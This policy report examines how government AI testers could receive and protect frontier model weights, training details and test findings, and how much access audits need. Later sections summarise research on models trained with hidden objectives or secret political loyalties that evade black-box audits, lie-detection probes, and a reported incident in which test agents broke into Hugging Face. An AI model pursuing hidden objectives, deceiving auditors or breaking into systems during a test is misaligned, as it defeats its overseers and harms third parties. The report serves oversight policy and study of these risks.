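# Protecting frontier model weights and proprietary data entrusted to government overseers

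## What government overseers would hold, and who has access today

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train. Since 2024, government bodies in the United States and Britain have tested such models, often before release, for abilities that could do serious harm, mainly help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. A shallow test requires little more than a user account on the developer's service, but a deeper one may require material the developer guards closely: the model itself, details of how the developer made it, or a version without its safeguards. In this report, an overseer is a government body that tests, inspects or regulates AI models, by agreement or by legal power. Once an overseer holds such material, the developer relies on the overseer's security, and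 on the law that governs the overseer's files, to protect it.

### The material

Weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. They differ from anything else an overseer might hold because whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. A developer that spots abuse on its own service can close the account, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights. The thief can also train the copy a little further, for a tiny fraction of the original cost, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A competitor would get the product of a very expensive training run for nothing. If the weights reached the public, anyone with the hardware could run or retrain the model, and the release could not be undone.

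The file is large but portable. Its size is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 1.05 terabytes at one byte, a more compact format that gives up some precision. Either version fits on one portable drive, and someone could copy the larger one out of a building over a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. Running the copy is harder because holding the weights in working memory takes a server full of specialised chips, which is out of reach for most hobbyists but not for a state or a company.

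Training details are the data, code, methods and settings that a developer used to make a model. They are valuable even without the weights, because a competitor could learn from them which of many costly experiments worked. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that competitors could steal such design choices and adversaries could exploit them. It adds that an evaluator who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, even without taking any documents. The general public could do less with training details, though copyright holders would be interested in a list of training data.

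Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" model is a version with reduced safeguards. It has no trained refusals, so testers can measure what it can do even on requests it would otherwise refuse. This also makes it useful to a criminal, who would need only a tester's login and would not have to copy anything. Charnock and colleagues describe a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. A rival company would gain much less, since it presumably has unguarded models of its own.

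Evaluation results range from a harmless score to a working attack. In July 2025 the US testing centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time, and under certain circumstances it could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, after which a stolen copy of the report would have been of little use.

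Other findings stay dangerous for longer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The discovery led the company to restructure its defences rather than patch a single flaw. Findings about what a model is good at, such as writing attack code, can't be patched at all. A thief could use them to decide which model to steal, and they may embarrass the developer if they become public.

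Finally, overseers would hold descriptions of the developer's own security, covering where the weights are stored, who can access them, and how the company watches for intruders. This information would be of almost no use to a competitor, but it would help a thief plan how to steal the weights. An overseer has to collect it to check whether a developer can protect its weights, which creates a second copy in a place the developer does not control.

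### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers classify access by how far into the model they can see. With black-box access, they send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. With grey-box access, they also see some internal values, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can see or change the internals, for example by recording the activity inside the network (its hidden activations) or by training the model further (fine-tuning). The line between grey-box and white-box access is a little blurred, since Charnock and colleagues count access to some hidden activations as grey-box and full access to them as white-box.

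Deeper access is generally more sensitive, but black-box access can also be dangerous. A helpful-only model is among the most dangerous things a tester can use, even with only black-box access through an ordinary text interface. Grey-box access carries a subtler risk, since researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

A tester can have white-box access without possessing the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own machines and let outsiders run agreed operations on the model's internals through an interface, which the literature calls structured access. Public statements about government testing tend to cover how deeply the tester can examine a model, but not who holds the weights.

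### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The memoranda concern "access to major new models" before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

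On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, and said that the two older agreements had been renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the fullest official account of the centre's work, reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part, so people outside CAISI's staff might also handle a developer's material.

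The Commerce Department had taken that account down by May 11, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report based on interviews with current and former officials, traced the deletion to the White House, which told CAISI that the notice would conflict with a planned executive order. That order, Executive Order 14409, came in June and set up a voluntary programme for reviewing frontier models before release. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

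A developer deciding what to hand over would also want to know how stable CAISI is, since material given to it today could sit with a different agency in a year. The signs are poor. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities, including its agreements with developers, into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. Gold reported that some officials would rather route testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, and put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its funding at less than $15 million a year. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the budget as $10 million, and reports that the centre has no permanent director and that a White House office recently asked its officials to report to it informally. The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence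 (CAISSI), though it is still part of NIST and NIST's accounts of the agreements use the old name.

### Whether CAISI ever holds weights

In its public accounts of the agreements, NIST does not mention weights or say who runs the computers that hold the tested models.

A November 2024 technical report comes closest to showing whether government testers hold a copy of the model or send prompts to the developer's servers. In it, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British institutes then called themselves, described how they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their software repeatedly sent the model a text prompt, turned its reply into a command and ran the command in a sandbox (a software environment closed off from the rest of the computer) until the task ended. The institutes identified the model by its name in Anthropic's API (the interface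 through which outside programs use it) and had access for a limited period before release. This is consistent with the model running on Anthropic's own servers but does not prove it, because an agency could send prompts to a local copy in the same way.

The companies' accounts from September 2025 also suggest that government testers used the models without receiving the weights. Anthropic gave the two governments' testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with details of its safeguard architecture, documented vulnerabilities, and direct access to its classifiers' scores. OpenAI gave the British institute helpful-only variants and prototypes of its safeguards. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts, which would matter only if they were using OpenAI's service. Neither company mentions handing over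 weights.

Two phrases in the May 2026 announcement leave open the possibility that the government holds some weights itself. NIST wrote that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean a file or a login. It also mentioned support for classified testing. Classified networks are kept apart from the public internet, so a model tested on one has to run inside the protected environment, on machines that belong either to the government or to a cleared company. NIST has not said which. The most likely reading is that CAISI has worked mainly through models that developers host, at least in unclassified tests, but the public record does not confirm this or show whether the US government holds any frontier weights.

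### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, also tests by agreement. By the companies' own accounts, it has had some of the deepest access of any government body. From May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let the testers read the chain of thought of its internal monitoring models, showed them its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and turned off individual protections so they could probe the rest. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It has about three times CAISI's staff, by Gold's count.

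None of this gives UK AISI a right to the next model. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first giving it to the institute. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's report that this was the first time the institute had not received a major model before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. TNW had not verified the report independently, and Anthropic has not explained the decision.

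The US government can also block foreign governments' access to models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls that covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). During those weeks, an allied tester's access depended on a US licence, even if the developer wanted to grant it.

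The European Union's overseer, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under a statute, the AI Act, rather than under agreements. An accompanying code of practice asks signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues criticise the code for never spelling out what that means in practice. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the June controls arrived, and it had to work out what the controls meant for Europeans. In September Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Mythos 5, by then the older model.

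### Disclosure and theft

Material can leave an overseer lawfully or unlawfully. The agency may have to hand it to a court, a legislative committee, or someone who files a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that opens federal records to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a disloyal employee may also steal it. The two risks need largely separate protections, since encryption and guards do nothing against a valid court order. Lawyers use contracts, markings and statutes to limit lawful disclosure. Security engineers build the defences against theft and judge them by how capable an attacker they can withstand, which RAND, an American research organisation, grades on a scale from SL1 to SL5.

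The risks of theft and public disclosure also differ by type of material. Weights are mainly a target for theft, since an agency is very unlikely to release two terabytes of them in response to a public records request. Training details, evaluation results and descriptions of security end up in emails, slides and draft reports, which are what people request under FOIA. These files are also small enough to steal without anyone noticing the network traffic. An agency that tests models only on the developer's servers therefore avoids holding what a thief would most want, but barely reduces the risk of disclosure.

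## Why developers withhold weights and training details

No public account describes a developer giving its weights to a government tester, and few developers have explained why they withhold them. Their likely reasons can be inferred from remarks on related questions, research on access, and an earlier dispute in which American trading firms kept their source code from a regulator. Most of the objections stem from doubt that an agency can keep the material secret, but one would apply even if nothing leaked.

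### What developers fear losing

Weights and training details are valuable to a developer mainly because its competitors lack them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to keep safe because nobody can recall them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Nobody could recall a copy that leaked from an agency either. The argument also suits his company, which sells access to closed models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that rules based on this argument could entrench the largest developers.

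A leak could also leave the developer without legal remedies. Information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that gives its training methods to an agency without firm confidentiality terms may struggle to sue a competitor that uses them. This matters more for training details than for weights, because a rival that read about a method could adopt it without copying any file, and the developer might never find out.

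Every additional copy also gives thieves another target. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk. They suggest structured access, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and an on-site room for reviewing sensitive documents. These are good answers to a developer that objects to deep testing, but they do much less to protect a copy on a government server, because they work by keeping the material with the developer.

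People can also carry secrets from one employer to another, and the specialists who can test a frontier model have often helped to build one. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic equity to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article links his removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic rather than to any competitor's complaint, but a rival developer could reasonably have wondered what he would learn and where he would work next. For private auditors of AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods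 for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. A small agency that copied the idea would find it harder to recruit, since a long wait would put off many of the people it most needs.

Testing also takes up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company needs experienced staff to set up safeguards for evaluators and supervise them, and that a longer evaluation can interfere with a release. UK AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained to Politico in 2024 about companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Handing over weights could add to the burden at first, because the agency would probably need the developer's engineers to get the model running on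 unfamiliar machines. But an agency could relieve much of this burden with standard procedures or money.

### When the overseer is also a customer

A developer may also object to how the government itself would use the material, even if nothing leaks. An agency could pass a helpful-only model to an intelligence service, or a list of training data to government lawyers. The concern is greater when the government has other dealings with the developer. As a customer, it could use the testers' findings in a contract negotiation, or run its own copy of the model and stop paying. In litigation with the developer, it could search the material for evidence. If it sponsors a competing developer, it could give that competitor the weights. The US government has raised a similar objection abroad. *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) recalls that it had opposed China's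 efforts to see American companies' source code.

In 2026 Anthropic was in a serious dispute with the Pentagon while another part of the US government, CAISI, tested its models. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, by its own account, to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On March 4, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could compromise national security, under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Two months later, CAISI announced its renegotiated testing agreement with Anthropic.

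The courts have split over the designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government on one, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised national-security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration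 opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Other developers have reason to look closely at the majority's evidence, which included Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it performing certain tasks. Anthropic had given government testers the same kind of information in far more detail in 2025, when it shared its safeguard architecture with them. Nothing on the public record suggests that CAISI passed any of this to the Pentagon, which did not need it. But evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and the White House has not published its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what would keep a later disclosure out of a procurement file.

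The Pentagon could exclude Claude, but it could not easily change the model. If the department had held a copy of the weights and had people who knew how to work with them, it could have trained away Claude's restrictions without Anthropic's consent, whether or not the law allowed it.

The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 probably made developers more reluctant to share weights and training details with the government. CAISI's parent department imposed the controls days after the centre had apparently tested one of the models. Transformer concludes that the test had little influence on the decision, but developers will be hard to convince that the two events were unrelated.

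Developers seem to distinguish between agencies. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and some officials believed that the National Cyber Director wanted more say over testing. Companies including OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They may object less to government testing than to testing by security officials who have other uses for the results, or they may just prefer a tester that cannot stop a release.

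### Confidentiality as an excuse

Even a developer with little to protect would find it convenient to claim confidentiality, because deep testing can embarrass a company or delay a launch, and outsiders can hardly check whether material is too sensitive to show. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (hackers whom a company hires to attack its own systems) under carefully controlled terms. AI developers that do let outsiders in can substantially influence when assessments happen, what they cover and what the assessors publish.

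An agency can check whether the developer already gives someone else comparable access. Frontier developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so their weights often sit on hardware that another firm owns. Such a developer can't claim that it never lets weights onto an outsider's machines. It can still argue that the agency's security is worse, or that it could sue a cloud company for a breach more easily than it could sue the government. The agency can examine those claims and perhaps fix the problem. But a cloud host runs the model without studying it, and an ordinary customer gets only black-box access, so neither is a precedent for letting a tester examine the internals. A contractor who works on the weights directly would be a much better precedent.

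By this standard, secrecy alone does not easily explain Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Approved partners could use the model, and in the same week Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, quoted by TNW, concluded that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", and wants governments to make testing mandatory. But Anthropic may not have been avoiding scrutiny either. Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute did. If officials had already expressed that wish when Mythos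 5.1 came out, the decision was not wholly Anthropic's.

An agency can also test a developer's stated objection by offering different terms. A developer that fears theft should be willing to consider an inspection on its own premises, and one that fears misuse by other agencies should welcome a legal bar on sharing. If the developer rejects every arrangement, even those that keep the material in its own building, concern about secrecy is probably not the real reason.

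### Regulation AT

American futures traders successfully raised many of these objections a decade ago. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wanted to limit the risks of algorithmic trading, in which software places orders. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, share and futures prices had plunged and recovered very quickly. Two years later Knight Capital, a securities firm, lost more than $460 million because of a coding error.

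In December 2015 the CFTC's commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. One provision would have required trading firms to keep their source code, with a record of every material change, in a repository open to inspection under the CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rule. Staff would not have needed a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to inspect it (Mondaq, *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*). The proposal did not require firms to send in their code routinely, although some firms read it that way.

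The CFTC received 54 comment letters, and 19 more around a public roundtable in June 2016. Many traders described their code as valuable intellectual property, and some feared that hackers would steal it from government servers. Others doubted that CFTC staff would understand the code, or that anyone could diagnose a trading failure from it alone. Better Markets, which campaigns for stronger financial regulation, supported the source-code provisions and called them the most important part of the proposal, because a regulator could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data. The fund managers' association MFA accepted a duty to preserve code but objected to a "repository".

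Under the CFTC's November 2016 revision of *Regulation Automated Trading*, staff would no longer be able to obtain code through ordinary record-keeping rules. They would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for records that the commissioners had to approve. The CFTC argued that subpoenas were for investigating suspected violations, whereas its market-oversight staff might need code simply to understand a disruption.

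Giancarlo, then one of the three commissioners, voted against the revision. He argued that the CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena, so the issue was whether the owner had any say. A subpoena lets the owner contest the scope, timing and manner of the demand and claim legal privileges, and he saw no way to do this under the special call. The special call was no faster, since both required a vote. He also objected that material collected for oversight could be used for another purpose, because nothing in the rule stopped oversight staff from passing code to the enforcement division, which would then not need a subpoena.

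They also argued about the CFTC's own security. The CFTC cited laws that punish staff for disclosing trade secrets, with penalties that include prison. Giancarlo replied that those laws already existed, and pointed to recent breaches at other agencies. He noted that confidential information had been accidentally disclosed through the existing special-call process, and that an attack had crashed the CFTC's servers hours after firms learned that the revision was going ahead. He wanted the rule to guarantee that staff would review code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and would return it afterwards. The CFTC had mentioned on-site inspection and offline computers as possible precautions, but only in its non-binding commentary.

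The CFTC never adopted either version. Its commissioners voted three to two in 2020 to withdraw both, and its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rules out any proposal to make market participants divulge source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan "likely unconstitutional", but the rule never took effect, so no court tested that claim. Firms had fought compulsory registration and detailed risk controls as well as source code access. Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, argued that objections to a few provisions did not justify discarding the rest.

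The CFTC kept its subpoena power, so it could still inspect the traders, but they could contest each demand. Their objection looks sincere on this point, since several of them had said they would accept subpoenas. The CFTC could have answered much of the security argument by writing its own suggested precautions into the rule, though this might not have resolved the other complaints.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

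Training details are much like trading code, since reading them gives away the secret. But a tester learns little from reading a trillion weights and has to run the model instead, which takes far more hardware than the offline computers the CFTC had in mind. However, structured access lets a tester examine the weights while they stay with the developer. Traders had no real equivalent, because an inspector can't study source code without seeing it.

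The CFTC wanted code mainly to work out what had gone wrong after a disruption, and could usually wait for a subpoena. AI testers want to examine a model before its release, when a few weeks of legal argument could take up all the time available. The CFTC could also still subpoena code after it gave up its rule, but CAISI has no subpoena power and must accept a developer's refusal.

A stolen trading algorithm mostly hurts its owner and is likely to lose value as markets change. Stolen model weights could help strangers carry out cyberattacks, so the public has an interest in the developer keeping them secret as well as in the testing. Regulation AT would have covered about 120 firms, according to a CFTC estimate reported by JD Supra, while only five developers have announced agreements with CAISI. An agency dealing with five companies can negotiate protections for each model separately, which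 would have been much harder for the CFTC.

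## Deciding how much access an oversight question needs

An agency that negotiates with each developer separately can start by asking for less access. Material the agency never receives is the safest, because nobody can steal it from the agency's servers or demand it from its files. The agency writes down the question it has to answer, lists the tests that would answer it, and asks for the least access needed to run them. Suppose it wants to know whether a model can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. It needs a helpful-only model, plenty of queries, and people who can judge the answers. It does not need the training code, and the weights can stay with the developer.

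Much of the debate about audits instead starts with a level of access and moves to the tests it would permit. Charnock and colleagues propose three such levels. The first combines black-box access with basic information about the model, and they suggest it for minor updates. The second adds grey-box access and fuller information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. The third adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the results. Each level includes at least 20 business days of testing. The levels give agencies and developers a common vocabulary, but each combines access and information that a particular test needs with some that it doesn't. Charnock and colleagues let developers mix the levels, and an agency that started with the question it needed to answer would nearly always want a mix.

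Asking for too little access is also risky, since a shallow test can miss a dangerous ability and give false reassurance. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the case for deeper access, and Charnock and colleagues build on it. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones the tester thinks of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Casper and colleagues pointed to structured access and on-site testing as ways to provide deeper access, and did not conclude that developers should hand over weights.

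Almost all the evidence on what deeper access adds comes from small or openly available models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed frontier model.

### Access, queries and computing power

The most systematic measurements come from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied an auditor's access, data and compute together. Access ran from the model's answer alone, through the numerical score or word probabilities behind it, to the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries the auditor could make. Compute was the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit from whatever the auditor could see. They tested many combinations to find which gave equally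 good audits, and so when extra queries or a larger probe made up for missing access.

Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and its average prediction for another. They trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) with gaps of many sizes, and gave the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. They scored the probes by the average distance between the estimated and true gaps. A larger probe cut this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of deeper access is expected, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

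Access mattered far more in the second task, which was to catch a developer cheating. The auditor sent a query, and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. To make the switch hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose the closest input that the model would put in the opposite class with similar confidence. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from manipulated responses.

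With only the model's prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, seeing the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, nearest the input, added 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, so the typical probe still made many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and probe size hardly mattered above the minimum.

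This result should worry an agency most, because a government tester that uses a model on the developer's servers relies on the developer for every response. In the experiment, a probe could detect that the internal values did not fit the query because they came from the substituted input. A developer more determined to cheat could fabricate the internal values too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect it.

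The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The examples came from a public collection of honest and dishonest replies, most of them produced by instructing the model to deceive. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average. Access to each earlier layer added 0.01 or less.

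Extra data partly made up for missing access. Going from 100 to 3,000 example conversations improved the score by about 0.17 when the auditor could not see any hidden layers, and by about 0.06 when it could see one. But 3,000 examples without a hidden layer still scored slightly worse (0.90) than 100 examples with one (0.92). With 3,000 examples and a hidden layer, the score reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 examples.

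An agency could reasonably ask for activations from one layer before asking for all of them. It should be wary of making this a fixed rule, because the benefit depended heavily on the model. The probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when they used only the text of the replies, and Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept helping.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model facing a harmful request picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, scores for Llama and Mistral fell roughly to chance. Deeper access sometimes made the results worse, probably because a probe with more access can fit too closely to the lies it was trained on. An agency looking for deception in a new model would face this problem,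 because it would not know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

These simulated audits were easier than real ones in several ways. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answer in every case and used those answers to train the probes. Their charts of equally good combinations show the best of 64 runs on the test data, a choice no real auditor could make. The classifiers in the first two tasks took just five numbers as input. But a better method might get more out of the same access, so a poor score does not prove that the access was insufficient. Goyal and colleagues left access to weights and training data for future work and tested only levels of access that a developer could provide through an interface, so the study is not evidence for or against an agency holding a copy of the model.

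### Finding a hidden objective

A model might pursue an objective that its developer does not know about, or that someone planted in it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with such an objective and asked auditors to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, auditors with the weights and the training data succeeded, and a team limited to an API failed. This is the clearest case for giving auditors more access, but the comparison alone does not show whether an agency would need the weights or the training data.

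Later work suggests that the training data may matter more. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight Qwen models of three sizes to secretly serve one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, including through violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. Lamerton and Roger then tested five black-box techniques, such as questioning the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. None exposed the loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured, even if they knew what triggered it. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one of the models.

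Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate sampled training conversations by how concerning they looked. It could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Those examples openly encouraged extremism, so subtler ones might go undetected. The check also depends on the developer providing all of the data. But an agency could agree on the search with the developer, have it run on the developer's machines, and take away only the suspicious examples.

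The case for examining a model's internals to find hidden behaviours is weaker than one might expect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. They gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often one of its ten final guesses was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

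White-box tools helped on some of the easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they did little for the harder ones. One tool, which alters the model's activations to push it towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3% overall. Part of the problem was the investigator, a fairly small model that often failed to use good evidence that a tool produced. Human experts might do better with the same tools.

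The result also varies with what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in clinical models. All three white-box tools it tested helped an auditing agent find the racial biases, but altering activations lowered the agent's success rate on age bias by 0.21.

The best tools in AuditBench needed more access than a customer gets through a chat window. With one, the investigator wrote the opening of the model's reply. With another, it fed the model raw text without the markers that separate user from assistant. A commercial service may not permit either, but a developer could allow an agency to do both without revealing anything about the model's internals. An agency worried about hidden objectives should therefore ask for these permissions before it asks for activations.

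### What the Hugging Face investigators received

An agency can answer many oversight questions about events from records, without using the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms as narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

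METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own account, confirms all of this but makes the terms look somewhat better. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators were always free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and they say the report notes any other removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest.

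OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, along with roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

Who selects the records can matter as much as how many there are. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. They could then test whether the set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant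 activity on the board. An agency could use the same method in other investigations if there are two sets of records that ought to match, both of which can stay with the developer.

The seven questions suited this material. They covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
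- whether the test itself had contributed, a question OpenAI asked to add

The agreement left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which an investigator could hardly establish without running the model. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, which would have required training details. But limited access does not explain every omission. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had conducted its own inquiry, although they could have learned a good deal about both from records and interviews.

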